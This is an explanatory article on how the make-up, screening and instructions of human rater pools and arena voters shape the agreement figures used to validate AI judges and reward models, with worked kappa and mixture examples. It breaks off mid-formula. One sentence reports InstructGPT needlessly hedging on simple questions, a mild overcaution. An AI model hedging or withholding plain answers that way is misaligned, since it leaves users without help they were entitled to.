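# How Raters' Demographics and Beliefs Decide Which Human Preferences an AI Judge Matches

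## What it means for an AI judge to agree with humans

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models, a job that only people used to do. To find out whether a new chatbot writes better answers than the old one, a team can show the judge a question with both answers and take its choice as the result. Teams usually defend this practice with an agreement figure, which is the share of test cases where the judge chose the same answer as human raters (80%, for instance). Raters are people who label or compare texts, such as paid annotators, subject experts or visitors voting on a website. They often disagree, partly along lines of identity, politics, beliefs and country, so an agreement figure depends on who the raters are as well as on the judge.

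### Judges and reward models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of setting up a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of ten. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which helps most with mathematics.

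Many AI judges are general-purpose models working from a written prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train on pairs of answers in which a human rater chose one, until the model tends to give the chosen answers higher scores. A reward model scores each answer separately, so *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, counts the higher-scoring answer as its choice. Developers often use reward models to train other models.

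AI judges are appealing mostly because they are fast and cheap. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks from 21 AI judges, with list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. A judge can also write out reasons for its verdict. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) follow an earlier survey in listing three uses for AI judges: measuring model performance, improving models during training, and labeling or generating data. They argue that adoption has outpaced checks on whether the judges measure what developers think they measure.

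### How developers validate a judge

To validate an AI judge, developers usually choose a set of items, collect human labels for them, run the judge on the same items and report the agreement rate, which is the share of items where the judge's label matches the human label. When several people label each item, developers commonly merge their answers into one reference label, often by majority vote, and score the judge against that. The people who label the items are the rater pool, and their labels represent "humans" in the agreement rate.

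*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with three experts' labels on each of 1,994 samples, and acknowledged that the labels may reflect the perspectives of a North American pool. Researchers conventionally consider a judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, had five experts label the items and compared the judge's agreement with the experts to the agreement within each of the ten pairs of experts.

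The convention goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then the strongest judge they tested, agreed with human raters on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. People still cite this as "over 80% agreement, the same as humans." Those rates leave out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans also depended on the gap in quality between the two competing models, rising from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better, so almost any judge will look good on a test set full of lopsided comparisons.

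Chehbouni and colleagues raise the more basic objection that agreement with humans counts as evidence only if the human labels are sound. They cite a review of twenty years of text-generation research that found vague instructions to annotators and inconsistent definitions of the qualities being tested.

### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that flips a coin between two answers will match a human half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that removes the share chance alone would produce:

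kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often the judge and the human each use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented test sets of 100 comparisons, each labeled by one judge and one human.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose answer 1 | 45 | 80 |
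| Both choose answer 2 | 40 | 5 |
| Judge chooses 1, human chooses 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge chooses 2, human chooses 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the balanced set, the judge picks answer 1 in 55 cases and the human in 50, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In the skewed set, the judge and the human both pick answer 1 nearly every time, which makes 85% agreement easy to reach, and kappa falls to 0.32. On very lopsided sets, kappa can be very low even when the judge almost never errs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main table for this reason; on one of its validation sets, initial agreement was 49 out of 50.

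Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was between 0.338 and 0.413 lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time.

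Ties probably account for much of the gap between the 85% raw agreement rate and the kappa of 0.48 that Norman and colleagues cite as typical. Their raw rate leaves out the close calls that humans labeled ties, while their kappa appears to include them. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they take to be about one third on MT-Bench because it has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie). But with that chance rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, while the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted gives 0.49. The warning about the 85% figure still stands.

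The gap also varies by task. It averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is correct, and about 10 points on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappas can be much higher elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found ten studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 against human experts, with a median of 0.78.

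### Why the figure depends on who the raters were

Kappa corrects for luck. It does nothing about the make-up of the rater pool, because it compares the judge with whatever labels the pool produced. Suppose the pool contains two groups, A and B, whose members label comparable items. Let p be group A's share of the labels, a the judge's agreement rate with group A, and b its agreement rate with group B. Then

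reported agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A judge might agree with group A 82% of the time and with group B 62% of the time. If 90% of the labels come from group A, the developers will report an overall agreement of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.80. If the labels are split evenly, they will report 0.72, even though the judge and the views of both groups are the same.

The formula also shows that very different group rates can produce the same reported rate. If 90% of the pool is group A, a reported rate of 0.80 could come from a judge that agrees with both groups 80% of the time, or from one that agrees with group A 85% of the time and group B 35% of the time. Here b could be anything from 0 to 1, because a would only have to fall from 0.89 to 0.78 to compensate. If the pool is evenly split, a reported rate of 0.80 means b is at least 0.60.

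Majority voting further reduces the minority group's influence. Suppose three raters label each item, drawn at random from a pool that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the two groups hold opposite views on an item and members of each group vote alike, the majority label follows group A when at least two of the three raters belong to it, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Group B makes up a tenth of the raters but decides only about 3% of the contested labels. With five raters per item, it would decide fewer than 1%.

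| Group A's share of the pool | Reported agreement with individual raters | How often a majority of three follows group A on contested items | Reported agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 97% | 0.81 |

The last column uses the same judge but replaces p in the formula with the third column's figure. The gain in reported agreement is small, but it comes entirely from giving group B less weight. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that averaging or majority voting suppresses minority viewpoints, and that no way of merging conflicting preferences is value-neutral.

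Comparing the judge's agreement with human–human agreement does not solve the problem and can even favor a one-sided judge. On items where the groups hold opposite views, two raters drawn at random from the 90% pool give the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that always sides with group A matches a random rater 90% of the time, so it appears to agree with humans more than they agree with each other. This happens whenever group A makes up more than half the pool.

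In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) develop a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater, and they found much the same thing in a simulation. They created a larger and a smaller group of raters with different correct answers. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They intended this, because the test is meant to check whether a model preserves the signal that raters share. They recommend a different version for anyone who wants every group represented.

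A judge can also beat the human–human agreement rate for reasons other than differences between groups of raters. In a test of persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed 56% of the time, while the judge agreed with the majority label 72% of the time. Much of this gap arises because a majority label averages out individual errors, which still lower agreement between pairs. On average, 65% of raters sided with the majority, which is the fairer figure to compare with the judge's 72%. Neither the 65% nor the 72% shows whether the outvoted raters had anything in common.

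In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. They conclude that ambiguity in the texts and the rules drives much of the disagreement. If so, the make-up of the rater pool may hardly matter. But the three coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students at Harvard, so the study could hardly have shown a difference between social groups. Sorting texts under a fixed codebook also leaves less room for values than choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

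### When the judge's scores train other models

Overstating a judge's agreement with humans does limited damage if the judge only ranks finished systems, but it can do more if the judge's scores become the reward in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a formula for a common arrangement, in which developers write a list of weighted criteria and an answer earns the weight of each criterion the judge decides it meets. Training then pushes the model toward answers that earn more. The judging is cheap, and in one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps cost about $12 in judge fees.

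The choice of judge affects the trained model. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and found a substantial spread in the resulting scores. Developers who choose judges by agreement rate can therefore pass a skew in the rater pool on to the product. Suppose they compare the judge from the earlier example with one that agrees with each group 78% of the time. The first judge has the higher agreement rate in the 90% pool (80% to 78%) but the lower one in an even pool (72% to 78%).

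The effect can be much larger with reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out the ideal result of this procedure when raters are split between two answers. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its probability in the reference model multiplied by s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

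At β = 0.1, each answer's share of rater preferences is raised to the tenth power. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and 80% of raters prefer the first, the trained model will give the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12. If the public is evenly divided on a question along group lines but 90% of the raters come from group A, the procedure learns from the pool's 90–10 split, and the ideal trained model would almost never give group B's answer. The same skew moved a reported agreement rate only from 0.72 to 0.80.

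Two earlier papers made similar arguments. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argued that a single reward model aligns a system with the majority group. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argued that the penalty term can cause "preference collapse," in which minority opinions disappear.

These results are for ideal training, and real training runs may stop well short of them. Slocum and colleagues also point out that leaning toward the majority can help when disagreement is only noise. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement was random. Developers can check whether a given split is noise or a real difference between groups of people only if they know who gave each label.

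## Checking who the paid raters were

To find out whose labels an agreement rate is based on, a reader has to find the dataset the labels came from, and then the paper that describes how researchers hired the raters. A full account gives the raters' country and language, any test they had to pass, how many took part, how many labeled each item, and what the researchers recorded about their backgrounds. Many papers leave some of this out, and sometimes the labels turn out to have come from another AI model.

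### Tracing a result back to its raters

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA trained a reward model that scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the top result at the time. That score depends on both the benchmark's labels and the labels used to train the model. The researchers hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States to produce the training labels through Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

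The same comparison included five reward models that other teams had trained at least partly on data from GPT-4. Where GPT-4 supplied the judgments, any human preferences behind them came indirectly, from the people who had rated answers for GPT-4. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers hire and prepare annotators, found no information about those raters or the raters for OpenAI's follow-up work. Wang and colleagues made the same complaint about Meta, which said it used 10 million training samples for Llama 3 but gave no further details.

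Second-hand descriptions of rater pools can also be wrong. *Decoding Alignment* reports that 53% of the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. These numbers come from a survey in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which 53% of raters gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17% were American nationals. The published results do not include where the raters lived.

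Agreement between a judge and human raters also depends on whether they were given the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues studied how researchers reuse SummEval, a set of human-scored summaries often used to validate judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later teams gave their judges scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or asked which of two summaries was more fluent, and one team wrote its own definition of fluency. Agreement figures from these studies partly reflect the change in the task.

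### Six rater pools

The table below covers six pools of raters that researchers have used to train reward models or validate judges. Besides the InstructGPT and HelpSteer2 raters, it includes the crowdworkers who supplied Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for an early assistant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulates human feedback with AI models, and its developers checked the simulation against human raters.

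Several of these teams recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people earn a fee for each small online task, or on Upwork, a marketplace where freelancers can charge by the hour.

| Pool | Raters | How researchers chose them | What they labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the US or Southeast Asia | Mainly by agreement with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt, with one rater for most comparisons |
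| Helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | US workers from MTurk and Upwork, about 20 of whom produced some 80% of the data | By spot checks of their writing | Choices between two replies during the rater's own conversation |
| *AlpacaFarm* | MTurk workers | By a qualification test of 25 questions | Choices between two answers |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | 58 people, mostly graduate students | As experts, on the strength of their studies | At least 20 questions each, about 3,000 votes in all |
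| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 US-based English speakers from Scale AI | By a screening process, after which the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with others | Scores on five qualities, with 3.41 raters per answer on average |
| *Judge's Verdict* | North American professionals with a degree and native-level English | By a pilot of 350 tasks, with 80% accuracy required | Scores for accuracy against a correct answer, with three raters per sample |

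OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, is another common source. Because volunteers choose to take part, the pool will lean toward people with the time and interest to help build a chatbot. Wang and colleagues found that the quality of OpenAssistant's responses varied widely. They trained the same base model on each dataset, and it scored 79.1% on RewardBench with OpenAssistant and 88.8% with HelpSteer2.

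There is less information about the raters' backgrounds. Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary survey and received 19 replies. About three-quarters of those who replied were under 35, none were 65 or older, nearly 90% had a university degree, and 17%, or about three people, were American. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics or religion. Wang and colleagues give only the HelpSteer2 raters' country and language and a few gaps in their skills, such as coding. *Judge's Verdict* also gives its experts' education and work experience, but not their age, ethnicity or politics.

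Bai and colleagues also surveyed their raters, and like Ouyang and colleagues they kept the survey anonymous. This protects the raters, but nobody can match a label to the background of the person who gave it. Readers can therefore learn roughly who was in the pool, but not how often the judge agrees with any group in it. Most comparisons also had only one rater, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, which hides where raters would have disagreed.

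### How the raters differ from the public

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) includes one of the clearer comparisons between crowdworkers and the public. Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers, 307 of them from MTurk, to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, then asked about their backgrounds and compared the answers with US census figures. About 66% of the workers had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census. The racial difference was much smaller, with 79% describing themselves as White, compared with 75.8% in the census.

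Raters also tend to be young. Google's researchers found in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a dialogue model, that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among their crowdworkers, which they attributed to how they had recruited them. The raters for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), varied in age and nationality but were more likely to be White and American.

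The US census does not ask about party or ideology, so comparing a pool of raters with census data cannot show whether they lean left or right. American college graduates have tended to vote Democratic in recent elections, so a pool with twice the usual share of graduates may lean left. This is a guess about the group, and asking the raters would be more reliable.

Some researchers report the demographics of the recruiting website's workers instead of those of the raters they hired. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) did not collect demographic information and quoted a 2018 study of MTurk instead. In that study, 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India, and 80% were born after 1970. Women made up 55% of the American workers but only 35% of the Indian ones. These figures describe MTurk workers in 2018, and a project's own raters may be quite different if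 the project admits only one country or sets a qualification test.

Even accurate figures for a pool's members can mislead, because some raters produce far more labels than others. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A group that made up a third of the workers would have produced about 8% of the attacks if it included none of those 50, and about 84% if it included all of them, assuming that workers were equally productive within the 50 and within the rest. The mixture formula in the previous section uses the group's share of the labels, but a survey of the raters gives only its share of the people.

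The way researchers pay raters can also change these shares. Bai and colleagues had a core group of about 30 workers, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, but the MTurk half usually produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a given week. MTurk workers earned a fee for each task, which encouraged them to work quickly, and they tended to take on more work.

### How screening narrows the pool

Researchers screen raters because some people answer carelessly or misunderstand the task. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that raters are usually expected to have a good education and excellent English, and gives InstructGPT as an example of filtering raters by their agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues labeled texts for sensitive content, including toxic and political material, and ranked model answers, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates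 also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers asked this because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria but wanted a team that could cover many groups.

Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers removes careless raters, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose half the candidates belong to group A, who agree with the researchers on 80% of items, and half to group B, who agree on 70% because of differences of opinion. If the researchers keep everyone who matches them on at least 75% of a test, they will keep a larger share of group A than of group B.

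| Length of test | Group A who pass | Group B who pass | Group A's share of the final pool | Judge's reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 20 items | 80% | 42% | 66% | 0.75 |
| 100 items | 91% | 16% | 85% | 0.79 |

The last column uses the judge from the previous section, which agrees with group A 82% of the time and with group B 62%. Its reported agreement rises by seven points although the judge never changes. The longer test better measures agreement with the researchers, so it excludes more of group B.

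The InstructGPT results suggest that real screening may have milder effects. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters from the same two vendors without screening them. These raters ranked the models in much the same order, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened raters. But the people available through those vendors were probably already alike. Raters also had few chances to differ over values, since only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinions and 1.1% asked for moral judgments. A 30-point difference in agreement between the two sets of raters on the opinion prompts would change the overall rate by only about two points.

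Researchers can also narrow a pool after labeling. For HelpSteer2, three raters scored each answer from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three labels that agreed most. If the first three raters gave 4, 4 and 1 and the next two gave 3 and 1, the dataset would keep 4, 4 and 3. The average would be 3.7 instead of 2.6 because the dataset would leave out the two raters who found the answer poor.

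The vendor also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were too far apart. In all, they and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations. Cohen's kappa between raters on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines probably account for part of the gain, but choosing the three closest labels out of five would raise kappa even if the raters had answered at random. In a follow-up by the same group, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), keeping the three closest labels and dropping the most disputed items raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 with no new labeling. Also dropping items with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878.

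Wang and colleagues chose their cutoff knowing that raters may disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstanding. They filtered the data partly because noisy labels can confuse a reward model in training. But validating a judge on the filtered data tests it on the items and raters for which agreement was easiest.

Bai and colleagues decided not to screen crowdworkers for agreement. They let the workers use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a diversity of views would make up for less checking, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. When they tried having workers review one another's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so an agreement test would have penalized them for their choice of subject. The team did select for workers whose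 conversations were sophisticated and varied, which may favor the well educated. It also moved away from using international workers after informal spot checks suggested that their data was worse.

A screening test can also avoid asking for opinions. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), online workers took a test that people of any political view can pass if they are paying attention. The researchers asked them how many times R appears in "strawberry" and how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. They also asked for a recipe that used four given ingredients.

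### Rules or personal opinions

Written guidelines can narrow the range of views in a dataset without removing any raters. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write rules and ask raters to apply them regardless of their own views. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for the raters' own views and treat disagreement as information. For example, a devout rater and an atheist should give the same label when asked whether a joke breaks a rule against mocking a religion, but they may well give different ones when asked whether it offends them.

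The InstructGPT project was largely prescriptive. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness on most tasks in the final evaluation. A useful answer to a dangerous request could therefore win under the first instructions and lose under the second, even if the raters' own views stayed the same.

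The raters' instructions for judging toxic text set the middle score for text that was slightly toxic or "could be considered toxic by some people." A rater who saw nothing wrong with a passage was therefore supposed to give it that score if others might object. Instructions like these can also affect the trained model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts.

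When raters follow rules closely, their backgrounds matter less and the people who wrote the rules matter more. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. High agreement with such labels shows that a judge applies the rules as the raters did, but not whether the public would like the same answers. To find that out, a developer needs descriptive labels from a pool that resembles the public.

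Many projects mix the two approaches. Bai and colleagues relied on the workers' intuitions but also told them that "lying isn't helpful" and advised them not to reward invented facts. The workers' labels probably reflect Anthropic's rules more closely on honesty than on other matters, such as friendliness.

### When a narrow pool is what you want

For many tasks, researchers are right to narrow the pool of raters. *Judge's Verdict* tested judges on answers to factual questions, some of them about company documents or technical support. Raters compared each answer with a correct one and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0. A rater who cannot tell that an answer contradicts the source only adds errors, so it makes sense to require relevant expertise and 80% accuracy in a pilot. The final raters agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 27 reached what the researchers considered the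 top level, and four of those agreed with the raters more consistently than the raters usually agreed among themselves.

A similar defense applies, in part, to HelpSteer2. In the final dataset, answers' helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.943. The raters seem to have judged helpfulness largely by whether the answer was right, which leaves less room for their identity or politics to matter.

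The defense holds only for what the narrow pool can judge. Wang and colleagues removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code because their raters could not assess them. A judge validated on this data has been tested only on English conversation rated by Americans. Likewise, a top result in *Judge's Verdict* is good evidence that a judge can check an answer against a reference, but very weak evidence that it will agree with people about which of two replies is kinder or more offensive, where no reference answer exists.

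### Questions to ask of a validation result

Some of these questions need a look at the paper's appendix or an email to the researchers.

- Did people supply the labels, or did another AI model? If people did, did they and the judge get the same instructions and the same scale?
- Which country and language did the raters come from, and does the claim about the judge go beyond them?
- What did raters have to do to get in? A test of attention or factual knowledge raises fewer concerns than a test of agreement with the researchers on sensitive topics.
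- How many people produced most of the labels?
- How many raters labeled each item, and can you see their individual labels as well as the merged one?
- Did anyone drop raters, labels or items because of disagreement? If so, what is the judge's agreement rate on the full set?
- Did the instructions ask for the raters' own opinions, and if not, who wrote the rules?
- Does the demographic information describe the actual raters, and can anyone match it to their labels? If not, nobody can calculate the judge's agreement rate for each group without collecting new labels.

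## Checking who votes on public chatbot arenas

Some of the largest public collections of human judgments on chatbots come from volunteers on arenas, which are websites where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Nobody hires the voters, so there is no vendor or qualification test to ask about. A developer who validates an AI judge on arena votes may know even less about who supplied the labels than one who uses a paid pool.

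### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site picks two models, favoring pairs that earlier votes have not clearly ranked, and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can keep chatting, then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

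Models face different opponents, so nobody can rank them fairly by raw win rate. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a score, ξ, and predicts from the scores how often model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

If two models have equal scores, each is expected to win half the time. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a model that wins half its battles against strong opponents ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents.

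Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the time.

The formula has no term for the voter, so every vote has the same weight, and people who vote often have more influence than people who vote once.

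### Why researchers check AI judges against arena votes

Arenas collect many votes cheaply because visitors vote in return for free access to the models. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes, roughly 80 times as many as Zheng and colleagues had gathered for MT-Bench. Visitors also write their own questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions.

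Researchers soon began to grade AI-judged benchmarks by how well they reproduced the arena's ranking. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, compared three such benchmarks on 20 top models. After accounting for statistical uncertainty, the group found that agreement with Chatbot Arena was 26.1% for MT-Bench, 81.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0, and 89.1% for LMSYS's own benchmark, Arena-Hard. MT-Bench still had a rank correlation of 91.3% with the arena, which shows that a benchmark can put models in roughly the right order while barely separating the best ones.

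LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested reward models in the same way. The researchers used each one to train a copy of the same small language model, then put the copies on the arena and ranked them using 12,190 votes.

The case for treating the crowd as a reference rests partly on a check by Chiang and colleagues. They asked Berkeley graduate students to relabel battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, looking up facts as they went. The crowd agreed with these experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time for one pair of models and 79.4% for the other. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

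This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the battles were lopsided. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% to 81% of the crowd's votes and 83% to 89% of the experts', so chance alone would produce agreement of about 67% to 75%. A rough calculation that treats every vote as a win or a loss puts Cohen's kappa between the crowd and the experts between slightly below 0 and about 0.42. The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better overall, but this is little evidence that they agreed on individual votes, which developers use to validate a judge item by item. Comparing the crowd with students at the university where the site began also could not show how the site's voters differ from the public.

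### What Arena has published about its voters

Chiang and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users as of January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. The researchers ran the site but did not survey the voters. They made an informed guess that the users were mostly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" and wrote that this might bias the results.

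The figure of 90,000 users may also be inaccurate. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out that LMSYS identified users by their network addresses, so a university may be counted as one user, and someone who votes from home and from work may be counted as two. In the votes they studied from the public log up to August 2024, the most active 1% of these addresses accounted for 22% of the total.

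Arena's later descriptions of its voters are more flattering but no more precise. In a post about how the site works, LMArena says that its voters are unpaid, vote out of genuine interest and include "a diverse range of subject-matter experts," but the post gives no figures for their age, sex, country, education or occupation. LMArena tells users on its help page, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes."

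The help page is right about reliability. If a model wins about 58% of its battles, 10,000 votes measure that rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a million votes reduce the error to about a twentieth of a point. But more votes from the same kinds of people measure those people's preferences more precisely without making the voters more representative.

Other writers have filled the gap with estimates. An article on the website Dataku, for example, puts the share of men at 80% or more and describes the voters as disproportionately technical, but gives no source for the figure. Estimates like this are not evidence, even if they turn out to be right. Nobody could have calculated it from the public log, which contains the models, the vote, the time, the language and a scrambled identifier, but not the voter's sex or job.

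### How the mix of voters can change the winner

Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time among younger voters and 45% of the time among older ones. X's overall win rate is then

0.60 × (younger voters' share of the votes) + 0.45 × (older voters' share)

| Younger voters' share of the votes | X's win rate against Y | X's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | +70 |
| 85% | 57.8% | +54 |
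| 33.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 49.5% | −3 |
| 0% | 45.0% | −35 |

If younger people cast 85% of the votes, X has a comfortable lead. If they cast 30%, Y is narrowly ahead, even though the models and everyone's preferences are the same. X wins whenever younger people cast more than a third of the votes. An arena that recorded its voters' ages could correct for this by weighting the votes, but without the ages its operators can't tell which row of the table applies.

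A shift in who votes matters most when two models are close, as top models can be. Huang and colleagues developed a quick method for finding the votes that most affect a ranking. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, drops the most influential votes, and refits the whole ranking to check whether the order changes. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed the top model. The leading two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and in the two removed votes, one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

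This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect, and the dataset is old. Human voters aren't the cause, because removing nine of 49,938 votes was enough when an AI judge had cast them all. With the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 games swapped the top two teams in a ranking of professional basketball. MT-Bench was far more robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions may explain this, but it also had only six models, and a wide gap between the top models would make the ranking robust too.

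People validating an AI judge should ignore the exact order of nearly tied models. If two unusual votes can decide first place, a slightly different group of voters can too. Picking the same winner as the arena is then very weak evidence that the judge works well.

### HUMAINE, an arena with recruited voters

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built HUMAINE, an arena whose voters have known backgrounds, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Prolific supplied the voters and has an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

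The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They filled 22 groups, or strata: six by age (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or older in each country), eight by ethnicity and eight by politics, such as Republicans in the United States and Labour supporters in the United Kingdom. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

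Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. An AI model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

To analyze the votes, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties and the voter's groups. For a particular voter, the advantage of model A over model B is

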